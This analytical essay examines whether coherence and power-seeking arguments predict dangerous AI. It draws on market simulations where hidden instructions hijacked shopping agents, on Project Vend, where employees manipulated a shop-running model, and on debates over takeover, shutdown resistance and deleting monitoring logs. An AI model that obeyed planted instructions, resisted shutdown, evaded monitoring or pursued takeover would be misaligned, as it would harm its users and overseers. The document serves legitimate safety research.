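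*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of systems that make such fast choices, reports that a decoy can shift the scores of existing options by 3–12%, depending on the system and on how similar the decoy is to the other options. This could be a problem for software that sends each request to one of several tools, because adding a new tool could change which of the old tools handles a request unrelated to the new tool.

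The survey suggests detecting violations by checking whether any existing score moves by more than a threshold. But if the scores have to add up to one, adding a decoy will lower some of them even when the axiom holds. It's better to compare the ratios between scores. If scores of 0.6 and 0.4 fall to 0.54 and 0.36, for example, their ratio is still 3 to 2. An unrelated label is a particularly clear test because it contains no information about the customer's message. In Sen's example, by contrast, the guest who stays at home after an offer of cocaine has learned something from the longer menu.

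Budget choices would be a more demanding test. Mazeika and colleagues mention earlier studies in which language models behaved rationally, but these covered narrow tasks such as a handful of budget problems. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving a model a role, an income and a list of prices, and asking it to divide the money between goods. Researchers can then check the answers against GARP and measure any violations by how far the budgets must shrink to remove them, as in the supermarket study. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index expresses this as a score, with 1 for a consistent record.

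A perfect score on this index doesn't quite guarantee consistency. Suppose the fruit shopper buys 6 pears on Monday, when pears cost $2 and apples $1, and 4 of each fruit on Tuesday, when the prices are reversed. Tuesday's fruit would have cost the same $12 as the pears on Monday, while the pears would have cost only $6 on Tuesday. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking Monday's budget even slightly removes the violation, so the index is 1. As with human shoppers, we also learn little from the score unless the budgets cross where the model is likely to choose.

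### More offers and worse purchases

In ordinary use, an AI agent often has to find its options before choosing among them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers, while other AI agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. Each assistant could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay.

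A purchase counted as a success only if it met all the customer's requirements. If V is the value of having everything the customer wanted, F is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 otherwise, and P is the price, then the customer's utility was

U = V × F − P.

The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items, so V is $20 for a meal that costs $10 on average. A suitable meal for $9 gives the customer a utility of 11, and an unsuitable one at the same price gives −9.

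When the simulation gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The assistants did worse when they had to write their own searches. The commercial models still did better than picking at random among businesses with the right menu items, or taking the cheapest of these without checking the extras.

The researchers then varied how many search results each assistant received, from 3 to 100. In the larger restaurant market, total customer utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may be a poor guide to how it would perform with more.

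An assistant given 100 results can ignore all but the first three. If the search lists them in the same order, the assistant will do as well as it did with only three results. So the longer list didn't take away any good purchases, and the models lost utility by using it badly. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 only with three results would have missed most of this loss.

Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its customers didn't benefit. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting many unsuitable businesses fills an assistant's context with irrelevant information and makes the earliest proposals more likely to be poor.

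Assistants picked the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever picked the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first 60% of the time with contractors and the third only 13.3% of the time. A business's place in the search results made little difference for the leading models.

Taking the first acceptable offer needn't violate any preference axiom, because the assistant chooses between accepting and waiting without knowing what the other offers will be. But an assistant that never waits will miss every better offer that comes later, and businesses will gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell. Researchers also can't tell from such choices how the assistant weighs price against quality, so *PriceBench* tests for this habit first.

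Bansal and colleagues also let businesses use fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to the assistants. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the business that used them. So Sonnet 4.5 had largely overcome this weakness but still had an extreme form of another. The market was artificial, and the agents didn't learn from repeated purchases. The researchers think their market design may partly explain the harm from longer lists.

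### A shopkeeper that customers can talk round

Real customers can make offers that no experimenter has listed. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a language model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to Willison, its instructions were to make a profit from products bought wholesale, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the company's messaging system.

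The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss, especially tungsten cubes. The model was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and also changed the set-up. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. The model could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which the company considers one of the most useful changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

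Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times that number. Someone who measured only discounts would have seen a great improvement and missed that some of the generosity had moved to refunds and store credits.

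Other mistakes involved options that ordinary shopkeeping doesn't include. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash offered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and the two sides would later settle any difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that staff had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a colleague called Mihir was the real chief executive.

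The newer shop therefore avoided most routine losses, but it remained easy to fool with unusual proposals. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools, instructions and management all changed too. Anthropic adds that its employees had tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later tested both versions and also found ways to get free goods.

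It's also unclear whether Claudius was incoherent. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A shopkeeper who cares about pleasing customers as well as making money might choose to give things away. Each cube sold below cost was a loss by the owner's standard. To show that it was also a loss by the model's own standard, researchers would need to know how the model weighs profit against goodwill, and whether it does so consistently.

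### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" in a different sense in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence, which the researchers now call "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error.

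Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 99 and 101 also has an incoherence of 1, although its average squared error is only 1.

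Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

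Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but more incoherent. But telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

Results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, with a lot of noise. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means that they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

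Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its incoherence is 75%. The average of ten independent answers has a variance of 0.3, so incoherence falls to 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. This works for quiz questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on difficult tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that when developers specify the training goal badly, bias will dominate as models improve.

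In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that we can learn little about a model's danger from a high share of variance in its errors. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent despite making almost no errors, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. One of the researchers replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

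*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that this finding may reflect the questions rather than the models. Suppose a short argument can make only answer B look plausible, but a long one can make B, C or D look plausible. Any reasoner's answers to that question would then vary more across long attempts than across short ones. So comparing attempts at one question controls for its difficulty, but not for how many answers a long argument can support.

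*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence mixes three causes of failure. A model may lose track of information from earlier in a task, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. The post proposes repeating failed tasks with the needed information placed just before the decision, or with an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would be better evidence of wrong values. Its author expects that losing track of information explains most of the incoherence in long tasks, but hasn't run the test.

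Hägele and colleagues repeat one task and compare the results with the developer's target. A test of the preference axioms would compare choices from different menus, so their incoherence score does not measure violations of the axioms. For example, a taxi passenger who pays to go round the same circle every day has circular preferences but behaves identically each time. If the right answer is to stay at home, all the error is bias, and the passenger's incoherence is 0. An agent that is indifferent between two wrong answers and tosses a coin may score close to 1 without violating any axiom.

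### The same model with more options

To learn whether coherence on a short menu extends to a longer one, researchers need to test the same model on both. Mazeika and colleagues began to do this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. They then checked whether each answer was the option with the highest utility, as fitted to the model's choices between pairs. The largest models gave that option a little over 60% of the time.

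In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted new pairwise choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, telling them that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

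Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promises. Over 8,400 pairs, and leaving out ties, they preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. By contrast, when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, they preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped.

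Even a utility maximiser might have written equally well under both promises. Each prompt offers only one outcome, so a model that values both outcomes and loses nothing by trying harder should do its best either way. But the models wrote better when urged to, so they weren't already doing their best. They also wrote no better when promised an outcome they preferred than when promised nothing. They may have treated the promise as fiction. But some promises did affect their work, since they wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful.

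Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs shouldn't count as evidence that the same preferences guide a model's behaviour elsewhere. They cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

None of the experiments described here tests whether a model that is coherent over a short menu remains efficient when it can choose from many more plans, with its goal, information and thinking time held constant. Zhou and Ackerman changed the kind of task as well as the options, and had no measure of the best the model could have achieved in the wide setting. Bansal and colleagues kept the task fixed while lengthening the menu, but didn't test the same assistants for consistent preferences.

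That experiment could use the two work sites. Researchers would tell a model to complete as many kits as possible, each with two widgets and a gadget, and start it on the wasteful schedule that yields 10 kits. One version would allow changes at a single site, another would allow any schedule for both sites, and a third would also let the model spend an hour rebuilding the machines at site B so that they make 8 gadgets an hour instead of 4. The table shows how a simple program would do if it only ever considered changing one site.

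| What the system may change | Most kits it could complete | Kits the simple program completes | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Both sites | 21.4 | 10 | 47% |
| Both sites and the machines at B | 26.4 | 10 | 38% |

A current model could probably solve this small puzzle by arithmetic. An adequate test would need dozens of sites, including some whose production rates the model has to discover as it works. Researchers should vary the order and wording of the options and run each model many times. They could then see whether the models that choose most consistently in the one-site version also waste the least in the others.

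If a model misses a better schedule, the researchers should show it that schedule and ask again. If it switches at once, it had failed to think of the plan. If it understands the schedule and still refuses it, it must be following another goal or failing to act on the one it was given. Once the test works with an assigned goal, researchers could replace the kits with outcomes the model has ranked, and find out whether those rankings guide its plans when it has more options.

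## Which options matter for predicting dangerous behaviour

People who worry about advanced AI want to know whether a system that schedules work at two sites would also copy itself to another computer, move money out of the company's accounts or disable its off switch. It may never have had the chance to do any of these things in training.

### The argument with its options filled in

If we specify an option space in each of the four steps of the argument about advanced AI, we can see where such options enter it.

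1. If an agent's choices among a set of options fit no expected utility function, the agent follows a dominated strategy in that set, or will follow one if it meets the right offers from the set.
2. Training and competition will stop advanced AI systems from following dominated strategies among the offered options.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers over the offered options.
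4. Systems that maximise expected utility over their feasible options tend to seek power and to resist shutdown.

The last step is about a different kind of system from the one in step 3. Connecting the two steps requires the premise that a system that is efficient among the options it is offered will also be efficient among the feasible ones, which logic alone can't guarantee. The system's preferences must also concern results beyond its own actions, unlike those of Shah's twitching robot.

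Keeping to one option space throughout would close the gap, but the argument then runs into trouble elsewhere.

| Option space in every step | Is step 2 plausible? | What follows about power |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Yes, for waste that training or competition punishes | Little, if training never offered a way to gain power or resist shutdown |
| Conceivable | Partly, for waste that the system can notice and correct | The system will seek power if it can think of a workable plan that serves its goals |
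| Feasible | No, because no system could search every physically possible plan | A great deal, but from a false premise |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes a similar shift between moments in time. In his example, an agent refuses to lie now, even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. At each moment, its choices fit a utility function that gives great weight to not lying at that moment. The coherence theorems don't rule out a utility function that changes from one moment to the next, because time doesn't appear in them. The agent's refusal looks wasteful if we assume that it wants to minimise lies, since one lie would have prevented five.

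Carlsmith accepts that such an agent might be vulnerable to money pumps. But like Bales, he thinks other improvements often bring larger gains than removing inconsistencies, so the pressure to become consistent over time may be weak.

### What each option space can forecast

The options a system has been offered are a good basis for predicting its behaviour on familiar tasks. A system that has scheduled a thousand pairs of sites well will probably schedule the next pair well. But we can infer little from its record about how it would behave around an off switch, unless its training included one.

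But the offered options can include dangerous ones. If developers train a system by letting it type commands on a real computer, one of those commands might delete the log they use to monitor it. If deleting the log raises the reward, training will teach the system to do it. If deleting the log doesn't affect the reward, training won't teach the system either to delete it or to leave it alone.

To predict what a capable planner will do on an unfamiliar task, we need to know which options it can conceive of. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each step and checks every sequence. If it can check a million sequences, it can look six steps ahead. A second planner with a thousand times as much computing power can look nine steps ahead. If copying itself to another computer takes eight steps and is useful only once all eight are done, the second planner will consider it and the first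 never will, even though they have the same goals and feasible options.

Few real planners search this way. A system that has read about programs that copy themselves can treat "copy yourself" as a single step and then work out the details. So a system trained on a large amount of human writing may be able to think of dangerous plans long before it could find them by trial and error.

Feasible options limit the harm a system can do. If a cashier's key opens only a drawer with $500 in it, the cashier can steal at most $500 of the shop's cash, whatever they want and however well they plan. Safeguard designers should therefore start from the feasible options, including those the system hasn't considered yet. But we can't predict that a cashier will steal $500 just because they could.

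### Does efficiency spread to new options?

One reason to expect efficiency to spread is that planning is a general skill. The abilities a system needs to repair software, such as breaking a task into parts and recovering from errors, would also help it to copy itself. If it chooses plans by comparing their results, it can compare new kinds of plans in the same way. Such a system doesn't need separate training to predict that it will complete fewer kits while switched off.

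Self-modification could widen the range of options further. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to look for waste in situations they hadn't yet met. A system could also build a more efficient successor without changing itself.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023), a pseudonymous post that its author calls low-confidence speculation, argues that this picture doesn't fit the intelligent systems we know. A system is strongly coherent, in DragonGod's sense, if its decisions approximately maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals don't behave like this. Evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they ended up valuing play, friendship and love for their own sake. On this view, values are habits of decision that particular situations trigger, and training strengthens the habits that did well.

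A scheduling system of this kind might search hard for a better schedule whenever it sees a list of sites, but never search when it sees an off switch. It might even understand that disabling the switch would lead to more kits, and still not do it. Similarly, a person can agree that working every weekend would make them richer and feel no urge to do so.

A commenter on the post thinks that agents will resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about, but won't become utility maximisers in every context. Someone who loves dogs and diamonds can stop wasting money without adopting a single exchange rate between the two for all occasions. Adopting one might go against what they now care about. DragonGod makes this point by asking another critic whether they would take a pill that made them maximise a simple utility function.

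Both accounts could be true of different parts of one system. A language model might answer a customer out of habit and then, when someone asks it to raise profits over a year, search widely for plans and compare their results. Efficiency is much more likely to spread when it searches this way. So we should base forecasts on the options a system can conceive of while searching, and then ask which ones its habits or principles would lead it to reject. We can't answer that question from generality or from the experiments described above.

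### Counting end states

Some researchers have tried to show that power is useful for most goals, which would let us predict power-seeking without knowing a system's particular goal. Their results also depend on the options.

Suppose a robot can choose between two doors. The first leads only to an end state in which the robot is shut down. The second leads to three other end states, and the robot can choose among them. If all rankings of the four states are equally likely, the best state has a 3 in 4 chance of being behind the second door. If we block two of the states behind that door, one state remains behind each door, and the chance falls to 1 in 2. The robot then no longer tends to avoid shutdown, even though we know no more about its goals than before.

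In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove results of this kind for a large class of environments. Each state has a reward, and the agent follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. The paper defines "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. For example, suppose one of the robot's four end states is worth 10 and the others nothing. Three of the four places to put the 10 are behind the second door, so three of the four shuffled versions favour that door.

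They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

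If the agent can never leave s, and s has reward r, then V(s) = r/(1 − γ), and the formula gives r. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is the average of r, which is 1/2. If the agent can instead move freely among n states and stay in any of them, its power is the average of the highest of n random rewards, n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three. Permanent shutdown leaves the agent with one state, so it has the least power there.

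*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the same mathematics to get the opposite result. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, the agent's power there is 100/101, or about 0.99. Under most reward functions, the agent will therefore go to Dreamland rather than to a room with two or three states.

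Taken at face value, this result implies that developers can make an agent harmless by adding Dreamland to its options. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, which also casts doubt on the original argument about shutdown.

We can get a similar reversal with the two doors by describing the outcomes more finely. Suppose the robot can choose which of nine colours its warning light will show after shutdown. If we count each colour as a separate end state, there are nine states behind the shutdown door and three behind the other, so the best state is now behind the shutdown door 3 times in 4.

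Real goals are plausibly more likely to depend on what an active robot does than on the colour of a light. A defender of the theorems could say this, but it is an assumption about what the robot values, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on shuffled versions of them. If training has produced a robot that values shutdown most highly when someone asks for it, the robot will shut down when asked, even if most shuffled versions of its values would make it resist. We can learn about real systems from the shuffling only if training could easily have produced those other values. Turner and colleagues' results cover optimal policies, and they leave the extension to learned policies for later work.

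Seeking some power is also very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that the theorems on keeping options open don't establish this, and that an agent with harmless goals can become better able to achieve them without harming anyone.

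### Random desires and degrees of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were random. Gallow assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. In a single choice between two acts, such as dancing and gaining resources, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either.

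When there are more than two acts, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the utilities of the worlds follow the same bell curve. An act that could lead to many worlds mixes good results with bad ones, so its expected utility tends to be close to the average and is less likely to be the highest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

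Gallow finds two more biases when the agent makes several choices in a row. One is a bias towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be the best, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

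The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If an agent sees five prizes one at a time, and the game ends when it takes one, the first prize is the best only one time in five, so the agent passes it up 80% of the time.

An agent with random desires is biased towards options that lead to more choices, which is different from a bias towards staying alive. Suppose the agent can end a game safely, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the agent is more likely to play than a bias towards self-preservation would suggest. Whether these biases lead to dangerous behaviour depends on which options the agent faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to say how likely each kind of decision is. Gallow concludes that the biases support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

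Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the claim about power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts the argument that optimisation must produce such agents. Tarsney also treats the agent's utility function as random, favouring no outcome in advance, ruling out no range of utilities, and giving negligible probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

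Tarsney defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. If one position gives the agent every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent adjust each of the second's lotteries by shifting a little probability between any outcomes, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because an agent that stays alive can choose to do nothing, which brings about roughly what would have happened if it had died.

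The two philosophers disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Gallow's main results, each world includes the choice that led to it. Dying is then a different outcome from surviving and doing nothing, so a surviving agent can't reach every outcome it could have reached by dying, and it might prefer one of those.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

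| What the agent likes | It can rule out one outcome | It can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but one | 100% | 92% |
| Only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its favourite outcome. So we can't say which position an agent will find more attractive unless we know how easy it is to please.

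This problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power predicts much more if future systems have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes many resources. The prediction therefore depends on which options are feasible, which we can't learn from coherence. It also depends on Tarsney's assumption that goals are random, whereas developers try to choose their systems' goals.

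### When dangerous options open up

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers won't succeed in choosing those goals. As Carlsmith presents their case, training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. In their view, at least one drive is likely to be open-ended, so the system could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy.

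Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors drives that, given the options available to them, led them to eat well and have children. Technology later added ice cream and condoms to those options, and people with much the same drives began to behave in ways that selection would never have favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AI systems may behave strangely only in rare and extreme cases. But they expect a superintelligent system to face unfamiliar situations constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

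Carlsmith agrees that the motives of AI systems may be alien, and that it would be dangerous to let a system with slightly wrong goals optimise the whole future. But he doubts that this dooms the more modest project of building systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or taking over. Such a system only has to reject the dangerous options it actually meets, rather than behave well given every conceivable set of options.

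An AI system that recognises cats may use features no human would, and fail on pictures that would fool no human, yet still sort ordinary new photographs correctly. Similarly, if one system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training, the two concepts will differ in some cases but may still agree in the ones that matter. Sorting pictures of cats is easier than producing the most catlike picture possible, and Carlsmith thinks small differences in a concept likewise do less damage when a system uses it to filter actions than when it tries to maximise it.

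He also questions whether an open-ended drive would be enough to make a system attempt a takeover. The system might be satisfied with what it can get by permitted means, be afraid of failing, or dislike the acts that a takeover would require. We can put this in a simplified formula. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, G how much better success would be than the best permitted option, L how much worse failure would be, and C the system's aversion to the act itself. It attempts the takeover only if

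pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

If G is 10, L is 50 and C is 5, the system will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 92%. With a 50% chance, the left side comes to −25, and with a 99% chance it comes to 4.4. Better safeguards or a more favourable opportunity can therefore change what the system does even if its motives stay the same. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the system would have almost nothing to lose by attempting a takeover, so even a small open-ended drive would be enough to motivate an attempt. He thinks this is much less likely for systems of intermediate ability, and hopes to use those systems to help make later ones safe.

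But a system with many options needs only one acceptable route to takeover. Suppose its aversion to takeover comes mostly from a dislike of lying, and it finds a route that involves no lies. If C falls to 1, an 85% chance of success is enough. Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties for his proposal.

The comparison with photographs also leaves out the effect of search. A program that sorts photographs doesn't look for the ones it will get wrong, but a planner searches through plans and keeps those that pass its filter. Suppose the filter lets through one dangerous plan in 10,000. A planner that considers ten dangerous plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes. A planner that considers a million will find about a hundred, and will follow one of them if it scores higher than the safe plans. So a filter that works well when a system can conceive of few options may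 fail when it can conceive of many more. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about more intelligent systems, though only for systems that search widely and score plans by their results.

The two sides also disagree about how much the dangerous options will differ from the familiar ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new options to arrive together with a jump in ability, and doubt that developers can train systems on tasks close to the ones that matter. Carlsmith thinks developers could raise a system's ability while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it dangerous ones. Its good behaviour would then have to survive a smaller change, because only its options would be new. Carlsmith also worries that a system might behave well in tests only because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and this approach wouldn't solve that problem.

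Carlsmith notes that AI systems have already deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown, mostly to finish a task or to pursue goals that humans can easily understand. These cases don't fit the picture of a system with an alien plan for the future, but they show that a system can behave dangerously without having strange goals. They also show that good behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour once dangerous options are available.

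### Wasteful and dangerous

As we saw, a less coherent agent can defeat a more coherent one if it is sufficiently more capable. This complicates the argument so far, which has treated coherence as a step towards danger. Suppose a company's staff could make at most 100 kits a day and make 90. A rival AI system could make 1,000, but it schedules its work so badly that it makes only 400. The AI system wastes 60% of its potential, compared with the staff's 10%, but still makes more than four times as many kits.

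Higher output is dangerous only if the system also uses what it gains in ways that harm people, and people are unable to stop it. Neither condition requires coherence. For instance, a system could pollute a river to run a badly planned factory, and its owners could leave it running because it still earns more than the alternatives.

One commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that AI systems without a single fixed goal could gradually push humans out of the economy over 20 to 40 years. No system would have to plan this. Companies would hand over one task at a time because the systems were cheaper, until people had little influence over what the economy produced. The commenter expects someone to build a strongly coherent system long before this process ends, and thinks such a system would be the more immediate danger.

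The people or systems that build a strongly coherent system needn't be strongly coherent themselves. Humans aren't, and they are already trying to build more capable systems. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximiser, and that current training methods don't produce one. Another commenter answers that this could change within a few years, because someone could put a capable system inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal. If that works, showing that present systems are incoherent doesn't rule out danger from coherent ones.

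Incoherence does offer some protection against plans that need many steps to go right. If a system undoes its own work at 1% of steps, and any such mistake ruins the plan, it completes a plan of 500 steps with probability

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

But suppose it checks each step and gets one chance to repair a mistake, again with a 1% chance of failure. Each step now fails only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of completing the plan rises to

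0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The system's tendency to make mistakes hasn't changed. Whether it protects anyone depends on whether people notice the first mistake before the system does.

It also matters which choices are inconsistent. A system with circular preferences about file names may still consistently avoid shutdown. Inconsistency about shutdown itself doesn't make a system safe either. If 1,000 copies of a system each obey shutdown requests 99% of the time, about ten will keep running when all are asked to shut down. None would keep running if they were all able to obey and consistently ranked obeying such requests above everything else.
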